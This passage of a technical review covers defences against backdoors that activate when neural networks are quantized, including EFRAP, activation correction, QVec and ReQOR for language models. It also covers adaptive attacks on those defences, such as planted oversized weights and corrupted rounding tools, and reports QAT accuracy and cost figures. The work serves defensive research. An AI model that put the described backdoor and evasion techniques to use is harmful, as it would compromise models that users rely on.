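| CIFAR-10, Egashira, 8 bits | 94.3 / 97.5 | 94.1 / 7.9 | 94.0 / 6.8 | 89.5 / 43.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Egashira, 4 bits | 93.8 / 97.5 | 93.5 / 93.5 | 93.4 / 31.4 | 88.4 / 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Hong, 8 bits | 90.2 / 98.2 | 90.7 / 98.2 | 92.2 / 65.3 | 92.2 / 25.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Hong, 4 bits | 92.7 / 97.5 | 93.1 / 97.2 | 92.9 / 96.6 | 84.7 / 97.3 |
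| Tiny ImageNet, Hong, 8 bits | 58.8 / 99.7 | 58.9 / 98.8 | 59.2 / 4.9 | 3.3 / 96.3 |

The right amount of noise differs from row to row, and no amount worked against Hong and colleagues' attack at 4 bits. The size of the rounding step partly explains this. If weights are spread evenly between levels, noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ well below the step $s$ moves a fraction of about $0.8\,\sigma/s$ of them to another level. With the steps from the first rounding example, noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ would move about 16% of the weights at 8 bits but only 0.9% at 4 bits.

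### Flipping selected rounding decisions

In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li, Cai and colleagues presented a more selective repair called EFRAP at the 2024 computer vision conference CVPR. The attacker can plan how the rounding errors add up because standard software always rounds each weight to the nearest level. The error is tiny for a weight almost exactly on a level and grows to almost half a step for a weight near the midpoint between two levels. Li and colleagues therefore expected the weights with the largest errors, which they call *truncation errors*, to matter most to the backdoor.

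In one experiment, researchers flipped rounding decisions in three ResNet-18 networks with Ma and colleagues' backdoor, rounding down weights that would have rounded up and vice versa. Flipping the 10% of decisions with the largest rounding errors reduced attack success to nearly zero, while flipping those with the smallest errors was less effective. At 4 bits, however, the results fluctuated a lot and clean accuracy could fall sharply.

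The single neuron from the section on quantization-activated backdoors shows what one flip does. Its grid has steps of 0.5. The patch adds a weight of 2.30 to the score for the attacker's label, and the rest of the image adds −2.4. The attack succeeds if the total is above zero.

| Version | Weight | Error | Score with patch | Score without patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 2.30 | 0 | −0.10 | −2.40 |
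| Rounded to nearest | 2.50 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −2.40 |
| Flipped | 2.00 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −2.40 |

The flip disables the backdoor, adds only 0.10 to the error and has no effect on the clean image. Other flips do more harm. For example, a weight of 1.05 normally rounds to 1.0. If it multiplies a feature that has the value 1 in clean images, flipping it to 1.5 would increase the error in the neuron's output from 0.05 to 0.45.

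EFRAP looks for flips of the first kind. It gives each weight a variable $C$ between 0 (round down) and 1 (round up), and for each layer it minimises

$$\sum E\cdot D(C,\,1-R)\;+\;\lVert Wx-\hat W x\rVert^2\;+\;\sum\left(1-4\left(C-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

Here $R$ is the decision under nearest rounding and $E$ is the truncation error. $D$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when $C$ agrees with the flipped decision, so the first term rewards flips, especially of weights with large errors. The second term compares the layer's outputs on clean images $x$ before and after rounding, and so penalises flips that would change the network's normal behaviour. $\hat W$ holds the weights rounded according to $C$. The third term is zero only when every $C$ is exactly 0 or 1.

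The method needs unlabelled clean images equal to 1% of the dataset, and takes about seven minutes on one graphics card for a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again with clean accuracy first. For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the full-precision networks for 50 passes through a labelled 5% of the data and then rounded them normally.

| Attack | Precision | No defence | Fine-tuning | EFRAP |
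|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian | 8 bits | 88.6 / 99.9 | 90.6 / 1.7 | 91.5 / 1.1 |
| Tian | 4 bits | 90.3 / 99.5 | 89.5 / 8.3 | 90.9 / 2.8 |
| Hong | 8 bits | 91.7 / 99.2 | 93.9 / 3.1 | 93.3 / 1.0 |
| Hong | 4 bits | 88.6 / 100 | 91.8 / 4.0 | 92.7 / 2.1 |
| Ma | 8 bits | 85.2 / 99.1 | 85.3 / 99.0 | 86.5 / 2.4 |
| Ma | 4 bits | 81.3 / 96.7 | 81.0 / 98.6 | 85.2 / 2.3 |

Fine-tuning removed the first two backdoors, in line with Hong and colleagues' own result, but had no effect on the third. EFRAP reduced the attack success rates of all three to below 3%, and to below 5% on Tiny ImageNet.

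The networks with Ma and colleagues' backdoor had a full-precision accuracy of about 86%, compared with 93% for the originals. After longer training raised their accuracy to 93%, EFRAP at 8 bits reduced the attack success rate only to 7.3% and lowered accuracy by two points. At 4 bits, the attack success rate with EFRAP was still only 0.6%.

The supplement to *Nearest Is Not Dearest* also contains what seems to be the only test of QAT-style fine-tuning on a received model with a dormant backdoor. The researchers took networks containing Ma and colleagues' backdoor and fine-tuned them with rounding included, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through it. Attack success was 95.4% at 8 bits and 93.1% at 4 bits, only slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. They point out that the attacker had already included rounding in training, so including it again changes the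 gradients very little. The test covers only one attack, and a longer run on more data might work better, but the result is direct evidence against relying on QAT to clean a received model.

Truncation errors were a less important guide than the first experiment suggested. When the researchers gave all flips equal weight at 8 bits, attack success rose only from 2.4% to 3.0%. Preserving layer outputs matters much more, at least at 4 bits, where flipping without doing so reduced clean accuracy to 51.5%.

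### Attackers who know about EFRAP

The same researchers tried to defeat their own defence, EFRAP. They trained a network whose backdoor works both with nearest rounding and with every rounding decision flipped. At 8 bits, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time with every decision flipped, but only 1.7% of the time after EFRAP. EFRAP typically flips between 1% and 40% of the decisions in a layer, so its result resembles neither version the attacker prepared.

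EFRAP's designers also tried using random flips during the attacker's training, and running EFRAP itself inside the training loop. Running it at every step would have taken nearly 190 days on one graphics card, compared with 1.5 hours for the normal attack, so they ran a shortened version every 50 steps. These attacks either failed against EFRAP or ruined the network's accuracy. The results are encouraging, but the same people designed the defence and the attacks, and the shortened version may have been too crude to represent a determined attacker.

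### Matching the full-precision activations

A second repair, also from 2024, relies mainly on preserving the layer outputs. In *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors*, Li, Cai and a partly different team looked for the neurons most important to Ma and colleagues' backdoor, those whose removal most increases the loss on triggered images. Quantization noticeably shifted these neurons' typical outputs, most on triggered images but also on clean ones, so a user can detect and correct some of the shift without knowing the trigger.

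The repair, *layer-wise activation correction*, works through the quantized network one layer at a time. It adjusts the layer's weights until its outputs match those of the same layer at full precision:

$$\min_{W}\;D\big(W_o\,I,\;Q(W)\,I\big)$$

Here $W_o$ denotes the original weights, $Q(W)$ the quantized ones, $I$ the layer's inputs and $D$ the distance between the two outputs. The method resembles QAT on a single layer, except that the target is the full-precision output instead of a label. It probably succeeds where fine-tuning fails because it treats the shifted outputs as errors even if the network already labels every clean image correctly.

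An optional second module adjusts the inputs to each layer to resemble the attacker's training data more closely. Many networks contain *batch normalization* layers, which store the average and spread of the values they received in training. The attacker trained on triggered images as well as clean ones, so these figures contain some information about the trigger.

With 5% of the data and no labels, the method reduced the success rate of all three attacks to at most 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on Tiny ImageNet. On two vision transformers at 4 bits, it reduced attack success from over 99% to 0.6%. In one 8-bit test, activation correction alone gave a rate of 2.2%, and adding the second module lowered this to 1.6%, mostly by making the results more consistent. The paper concludes that existing quantization tools that match activations to preserve accuracy are probably immune to these attacks.

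An attacker can try to defeat the repair by training the quantized and full-precision layers to give similar outputs, which would leave nothing to correct. In the only test of this, the repair reduced attack success from 99.6% to 1.7%.

Both repairs often increased clean accuracy at 4 bits. In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li and colleagues suggest that removing the backdoor frees capacity for the main task. But some of the gain must come from better rounding, because activation correction also improved 4-bit networks that never had a backdoor, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on Tiny ImageNet.

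### Subtracting the change that quantization makes

Yang and colleagues proposed a quicker repair, QVec, based on *task arithmetic*. Researchers in that field call the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning a task vector, and subtracting it tends to remove what the model learned. Yang and colleagues treat quantization as if it had taught the model a harmful task. They quantize the weights $W$ once, compute the change $\delta=Q(W)-W$, subtract a multiple of it and quantize again:

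$$W'=W-\alpha\delta,\qquad \tilde W=Q(W')$$

For the weight of 2.30, the change is +0.20. With $\alpha=0.3$, the corrected weight is 2.24, which rounds to 2.0 instead of 2.5, so the backdoor stays dormant.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how close this is to EFRAP's starting point. On an evenly spaced grid, a weight with rounding error $e$ ends up at a distance of $(1+\alpha)e$ from its old level. Its rounding decision flips if

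$$e>\frac{s}{2(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, this flips every rounding decision with an error above 0.385 steps, which is about 23% of decisions if errors are evenly spread. QVec therefore flips the decisions with the largest errors first, as in Li and colleagues' first experiment, but it has no term that protects the outputs of individual layers.

It protects accuracy only through the choice of $\alpha$. The user tries several values and rejects any that reduce accuracy below a set share of its original level, such as 98%. The published procedure then picks the remaining value with the lowest attack success, which a user without the trigger can't measure. The published results may therefore be somewhat better than a real user would get.

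Yang and colleagues also ran EFRAP and activation correction on their own attacked networks. All three methods usually reduced attack success to a few percent, but each sometimes failed. The table shows some of the harder cases, with the 98% limit for QVec.

| Network, dataset, attack and precision | No defence | EFRAP | Activation correction | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10, Hong, 8 bits | 88.4 / 96.6 | 91.4 / 47.5 | 92.3 / 9.7 | 90.6 / 0.4 |
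| VGG13, CIFAR-10, Hong, 4 bits | 87.4 / 96.6 | 91.4 / 0.8 | 89.8 / 5.2 | 88.0 / 10.1 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, Egashira, 4 bits | 92.9 / 97.3 | 88.8 / 5.4 | 89.0 / 5.4 | 90.9 / 18.2 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet, Egashira, 4 bits | 32.6 / 98.2 | 19.5 / 38.6 | 20.4 / 36.7 | 32.4 / 1.7 |

EFRAP's 47.5% on the first network is far worse than any result its designers reported. For a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet at 4 bits, no value of $\alpha$ met QVec's 98% limit, so the procedure left the backdoor in place.

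### Repairing language models

In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) leave the rounded weights of a language model unchanged and add a small correction to each layer. They run the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts, feed the same input to the quantized and full-precision versions of each layer, and record the difference between the outputs. They then find the few directions that account for most of these differences and restore the full-precision result along them. With 32 directions per layer, the correction adds about 3% to the model's memory.

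The tests covered four models with up to about 3 billion parameters. With all the observed directions restored, average attack success fell below 4% in most settings, with a worst case of 11.3%. The choice of directions matters. In one test, restoring the 32 leading directions reduced attack success from 76.4% to zero, while restoring 32 random ones left it at 64.3%.

ReQOR also worked on an attack that defeated other repairs. The attacker plants a few oversized weights, which make the rounding step so large that many ordinary weights round to zero. Quantization raised this attack's success rate to 68.2% on average. The rate was still 65.6% after QVec and 58.7% after Gaussian noise, but ReQOR reduced it to 6.9% with 32 directions and 0.3% with all of them. QVec failed because, as calculated above, a weight of a tenth of a step has a small rounding error, and QVec only moves it to 0.13 steps,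 which still rounds to zero.

Yang and colleagues had also tested QVec against oversized weights, with better results, but their version of the attack badly damaged the image classifiers it targeted. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who hide the harmful differences from harmless prompts.

### Ordinary and cryptographic backdoors

All these repairs depend on the full-precision model behaving well. EFRAP, activation correction and ReQOR explicitly use it as the reference, and the other two stay close to it. An ordinary learned backdoor is already active at full precision, so restoring the model's full-precision behaviour wouldn't remove it. Li and colleagues place such backdoors outside EFRAP's scope, and Yang and colleagues say that QVec doesn't guarantee protection against them.

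The nearest test on ordinary backdoors used only the optional module from activation correction. The researchers added it to two existing fine-tuning defences and tried seven common attacks on full-precision networks, so the test involved no rounding. With the weaker defence, the module reduced the success rate of an attack that blends a faint picture into the image from 87.8% to 71.4%. With the stronger one, the rate fell from 14.1% to 8.1%. The module helped in most cases, but fine-tuning on labelled data accounted for most of the reduction in attack success.

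More careful rounding might preserve an ordinary backdoor. Crude 4-bit rounding removed most of the backdoor from Hong and colleagues' unprepared ResNet-18 but also reduced its accuracy. A method that keeps each layer close to its full-precision behaviour would probably recover much of the accuracy, but it might also restore the backdoor. Nobody seems to have tested this.

None of the five repairs has a published test on a cryptographic backdoor either. They would not affect a signature checker that runs outside the network. The earlier formula gives a rough estimate for the backdoor whose secret key shifts every phase by half a cycle. Randomly flipping 40% of the first layer's rounding decisions, the top of EFRAP's usual range, multiplies the variance of the rounding errors by about 3.4. At 8 bits, the key would then flip about 72% of labels instead of 84%.

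The trials therefore give little support to the original proposal. They show that controlling how weights are rounded can stop quantization from activating a backdoor, but a user could also avoid that danger by keeping the model at full precision. The most effective repairs also make the low-precision model behave more like the full-precision one, whereas the proposal relies on low precision to remove a backdoor that works at full precision.

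For quantizing an untrusted model, these repairs are still a better first choice than QAT. QAT needs labelled data and trains the whole network, while EFRAP and activation correction need only a few unlabelled images. QVec needs labelled images to check accuracy, but no training. Against Ma and colleagues' backdoor, seven minutes of EFRAP also worked far better than fine-tuning through the rounding. The user must run the repair with trusted software, since a corrupted tool like QURA can insert a backdoor by choosing how weights are rounded. QAT from random starting weights takes much more computation, but it avoids the untrusted model.

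## Measurements of accuracy and cost

At 8 bits, most image classifiers lose about one percentage point of accuracy or less. At 4 bits, the loss ranges from nothing to a few points with a good method, and at 2 bits it is usually larger, even with QAT. The settings that preserve most of the accuracy, about 4 bits and above, also leave many of the triggers described so far intact, which limits the defence.

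### Accuracy at each bit-width

*ShiftQAT* (Buyuksolak, Okman and Ulkar, 2026) describes a QAT program for a small chip and compares it with earlier methods. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects results from many more papers. The table combines their ImageNet figures. Each cell gives the change in accuracy from full precision, in percentage points. A range means they list several methods, and a dash means they list none.

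| Network | Bits for weights / activations | Post-training quantization | QAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 / 8 | – | −0.6 to +0.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 / 8 | −2.5 to −0.3 | −1.9 to +0.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 / 4 | – | −0.3 to +0.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 / 2 | – | −4.9 to −2.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 8 / 8 | −0.4 | −1.0 to +0.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 / 8 | −3.4 to −0.6 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 / 4 | – | −4.4 to −0.5 |
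| DeiT-Small (vision transformer) | 8 / 8 | – | +0.3 |
| DeiT-Small | 4 / 4 | – | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| DeiT-Small | 2 / 2 | – | −7.8 to −4.2 |

The small gains probably come from the extra training in QAT, not from the lower numerical precision. The papers also used different starting networks and training schedules, so differences of about a percentage point between methods mean little.

On MobileNetV2 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the best rounding method lost 0.6 points of accuracy and the best QAT method lost 1.6. The comparison favours rounding, because the rounding method used a separate step size for each output channel, while the QAT methods used one for a whole layer. Still, a user who wants only 4-bit weights may not need QAT.

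The rounding method strongly affects accuracy at 4 bits. In *Quantization Range Estimation for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), rounding trained ResNets to 8 or 6 bits barely reduced their accuracy on CIFAR-10, and rounding them to 4 bits reduced it by at most one percentage point. But for one network on CIFAR-100, five 4-bit methods gave accuracies ranging from 3.7% to 73.4%. The drop to 52.7% in Pandey and Ye's CIFAR-10 test therefore reflects their simple rounding more than the number of bits.

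Vision transformers are harder to quantize without retraining. *FIMA-Q* (2025) reports that most existing methods lose substantial accuracy on them at 4 bits, and that some fail almost completely at 3 bits.

One-bit networks, whose weights and activations mostly take two values, normally need to be trained at that precision. *Beyond a Single Sign* (Gupta, Yayla and Kumar, 2026) reports about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 1-bit ResNet-18, roughly three points below a typical full-precision one. Its best 1-bit vision transformer reached only 75.8% on CIFAR-10 and 44.1% on CIFAR-100. Early 1-bit networks had much more difficulty with ImageNet. *1 bit is all we need* (2025) reports that two 1-bit versions of AlexNet from 2016 scored 41.8% and 44.2%, compared with about 56% for the full-precision network.

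### Why QAT recovers accuracy that rounding loses

QAT might do better at low precision only because it involves more training. Li, Ma and Cui (2026) tested this in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* by giving a second copy of each network the same amount of extra training at full precision, then rounding it with a method designed to preserve each layer's outputs. They rounded only the weights.

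| Network and dataset | Full precision | Bits | Extra ordinary training, then rounding | QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 2 | 84.5% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 3 | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 4 | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 2 | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 4 | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet | 72.1% | 3 | 56.7% | 66.6% |

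QAT improved the ResNets' accuracy at 2 bits but made no real difference at 4 bits. It raised the transformer's accuracy by ten percentage points at 3 bits. Plain rounding to the nearest level was much less accurate than either method at 3 bits, reaching 74.0% with ResNet-20 and 37.5% with DeiT-Tiny.

Their explanation is that a trained network sits in a flat region of the loss, which they call a basin, with steep walls around it. Small changes to the weights are harmless inside the basin, but a coarse grid can push the rounded weights into a wall. A version of their example with a single weight $w$ shows what happens next. Suppose the loss is

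$$\ell(w)=\tfrac12\max(|w-1.1|-0.2,\;0)^2$$

which is zero between 0.9 and 1.3, and the grid has steps of 0.5. Ordinary training might stop at 1.28, where the loss and its gradient are both zero. That weight rounds to 1.5, which is outside the basin, and more ordinary training won't move it. QAT measures the gradient at the rounded weight, where it is 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the master copy moves from 1.28 to 1.26 and then to 1.24, which rounds to 1.0, back inside the basin.

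With a finer grid, the rounded weight would probably have stayed in the basin from the start, which fits QAT's lack of any advantage on the ResNets at 4 bits. If the grid is so coarse that no level falls inside the basin, QAT can't fully repair the damage. *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated* (2025) instead widens the basin before rounding, and its ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 lost only 1.2 points from 4 bits to 2.

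If the training data contain poisoned examples, the same process can repair a backdoor that rounding would have broken, as in the earlier example of a narrow trigger.

### Training time and data

Post-training quantization needs very little data. Li, Ma and Cui rounded DeiT-Tiny using 128 calibration images, while QAT took ten passes through ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million labelled images on four graphics cards, or about 100,000 times as many image presentations. More elaborate rounding takes longer but is still manageable. In *Joint Post-Training Quantization of Vision Transformers with Learned Prompt-Guided Data Generation* (2026), rounding a vision transformer took 1 to 2.5 hours on a single graphics card, and using more than 10,000 calibration images brought no further improvement.

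QAT adds much less training for a user who was going to train the network anyway, because it can replace the end of the normal schedule. Buyuksolak and colleagues used it for the last 30 of 120 passes for ResNet-18 and the last 50 of 200 for MobileNetV2. Li, Ma and Cui switched to QAT for the last 20 of 200 passes on CIFAR-10. But this version is less attractive as a defence against poisoned data, because the network first learns from the poison at full precision.

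Training at very low precision can take longer. *BinaryAttention* (2026) reduces one part of a vision transformer, the comparison between pieces of the image, to 1 bit. It normally fine-tunes for 300 passes through ImageNet, although 100 passes brought three DeiT models to within 0.4 points of the baseline.

Trying several bit-widths multiplies the training time, unless the user trains one network that works at all of them. *Efficient Multi-bit Quantization Network Training via Weight Bias Correction* (2025) does this partly by training on a selected subset of the images, and was 5.75 times faster than dedicated training for ResNets on ImageNet.

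Using a more sophisticated gradient estimator is probably not worthwhile. *StableQAT* (2026) compared estimators on a language model with about a billion parameters. At 3 bits, its new estimator beat a method based on the ordinary straight-through estimator by 6.3 points after a short run with a low learning rate, but by only 0.6 points after a longer run with a higher learning rate. This fits the proof by Schoenbauer and colleagues that many estimators behave alike once the user adjusts the learning rate. An older smooth estimator took about 40% more training time and did worse at 3 bits in both runs.

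### Memory, latency and energy

The memory saving is easy to calculate. The ResNet-18 used for CIFAR-10 has about 11.2 million parameters, according to *BHViT* (2025). At 32 bits, or 4 bytes, each, they take up

$$11.2\times10^6\times4\text{ bytes}=44.8\text{ MB}$$

The same network needs 11.2 MB at 8 bits and 5.6 MB at 4 bits. Storing a separate step size for each of its roughly 4,800 output channels adds only about 0.02 MB. These savings do not apply during QAT, when the program still holds the master weights, their gradients and usually a momentum value for each weight. Together these take about 134 MB, excluding activations.

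Whether the network also runs faster depends on how the device does the arithmetic. Song and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Fake quantization | The program rounds the values but calculates in floating point |
| 2. Simulated integers | The program also imitates integer ranges and rounding, without running on integer hardware |
| 3. Partial integer deployment | The large multiplications use integers, but some functions stay in floating point |
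| 4. Full integer deployment | Every operation uses integers |

The first two levels save no time or energy, and the rounding adds a little computation. Many research results, including Pandey and Ye's 4-bit tests, are at the first level. At the fourth level, the 8-bit vision transformer I-ViT ran 3.7 to 4.1 times as fast as the 32-bit version. Systems that kept some functions in floating point sped up less.

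The third level also leaves room for the hardware-triggered backdoors described earlier, because some of the arithmetic is still in floating point.

Quantizing below 8 bits does not necessarily make a network faster. *GLF-Q* (2026) measured latency only at 8 bits because lower precision needs specialised hardware. Its networks ran 15% faster than those of *FIMA-Q* at the same precision, which the paper attributes to simpler functions between the large multiplications.

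Buyuksolak and colleagues measured networks on a real integer chip, the MAX78002. Both networks used a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights.

| Network | Weight memory | Time per image | Energy per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced MobileNetV2 | 2.03 MB | 14.6 ms | 5.1 mJ | 62.8% |
| Reduced ResNet-18 | 2.05 MB | 8.4 ms | 2.8 mJ | 53.2% |

The accuracies are low mainly because the full networks don't fit on the chip, so these versions are narrower and take smaller images. The time and energy figures exclude loading the weights and the image. They show that quantized classifiers can run on very little power, but not how much energy quantization saved, because the chip can't run floating-point networks for comparison. Energy comparisons at 8, 4 and 2 bits on the same device would be more useful here, but they are hard to find.

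Converting a network to integers can also reduce its accuracy, even if it performed well in simulation. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, trained three networks with QAT and then converted them with Google's LiteRT software. On CIFAR-10, simulated QAT had the highest average accuracy of all the compression methods they tried, but the converted ResNet-50 scored only 62.9%, compared with 88% for the original. Other converted versions worked well, including a ResNet-50 that scored 92.7% after pruning, weight sharing and QAT, so the use of integers alone did not cause the loss. A similar loss can occur on specialised hardware. *Accelerating Vision Transformers on Brain Processing Unit* (2026) reports a drop of 6.9% for DeiT-Small on ImageNet after quantization for an edge processor.

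QAT lets the user test the network in its rounded form only if the conversion preserves the network's behaviour, so the user should repeat the accuracy tests and any backdoor scan on the converted file.

### Corrupted images and adversarial examples

Testing accuracy only on clean images can miss other drawbacks of QAT. In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested QAT networks on ImageNet at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. They found that lower precision generally made networks more vulnerable to natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, and to small differences in how software decodes and resizes images. Noise and glass-like blur did the most harm, and changes in brightness did the least.

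Newer results are more mixed. In *Recti-Q* (2026), quantizing DeiT-Small cost up to 5.6 points of accuracy on severely corrupted ImageNet images, with the largest loss on images with altered contrast. A small add-on network recovered nearly half of that loss. By contrast, 31 of the 45 compressed networks that Da Silva and colleagues tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images did at least as well as the originals. Their score for each type of corruption $c$ is

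$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{compressed}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{original}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. They average this over 15 corruptions and express it as a percentage, so a score below 100 means fewer errors than the original.

A low score may only mean that the compressed network is a better classifier overall. The best ResNet-50 scored 76.7, making about 23% fewer errors on corrupted images than the original. But its errors on clean images fell by 39%, from 12% to 7.3%, so corruption hurt it more relative to its clean performance. The badly converted ResNet-50 scored 201.7, making about twice as many errors as the original.

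Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Xiao and colleagues found that quantized networks resist them better than full-precision ones, and that resistance generally increases as the bit-width falls. Quantization helped only against very small alterations, and larger ones still defeated nearly all the networks.

Resistance to adversarial examples measures how a network responds to changes that exploit its natural weaknesses, so it is not evidence that quantization removes a trigger somebody built in. A network's output could stay the same under every change of two pixel levels and still change when a white square appears in the corner. A network with no backdoor can also be easy to fool with adversarial examples.

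### The price of removing each kind of trigger

Networks described as 4-bit often have an 8-bit first layer. Buyuksolak and colleagues call this a long-standing convention, adopted because the first and last layers are the most sensitive to rounding, and they follow it on their own chip. Such a network still receives all 256 levels of each pixel, so a signature in the last bits of the image reaches it undamaged. A defender therefore can't use the small accuracy losses reported for 4-bit networks to estimate how much accuracy would be lost by rounding the image itself to 4 bits.

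The table lists each kind of trigger with the rounding that might stop it. The last column applies to an attacker who did not prepare for that rounding.

| Trigger | Rounding required | Cost in clean accuracy | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input change far smaller than one pixel level | 8-bit inputs | None for ordinary 8-bit images | Removed, apart from rare boundary crossings |
| Signature in the last bits of the pixels | Inputs coarser than 8 bits | No good measurements | Removed |
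| Secret key that shifts every phase | 4-bit weights in the first layer | Small in standard networks, unmeasured in this type | Key no better than a random shift |
| Learned white patch | No known bit-width | From nothing to several points | Usually survives at 8 bits, unpredictable at 4 |

The defence in the first row sacrifices almost nothing, but it's also the least useful, because an ordinary image file can't contain the trigger it stops. The phase backdoor is the clearest example of the mismatch between the precision that preserves accuracy and the precision that stops a backdoor. 8-bit weights, which barely reduce accuracy in standard networks, leave it largely working. Stopping it would take 4-bit weights in the layer that engineers usually keep at 8 bits.

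Using fewer bits, at a further loss of accuracy, may not help at all against the white patch. An image with one bit per colour value can still show a white square, and a 1-bit ResNet-18 that classifies 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly can very probably learn to recognise one. This is a prediction, because the backdoor experiments described earlier did not go below 4 bits.

The missing figure for coarser inputs would be easy to obtain by training ordinary classifiers on images reduced to 64, 32 and 16 levels and measuring their clean accuracy.
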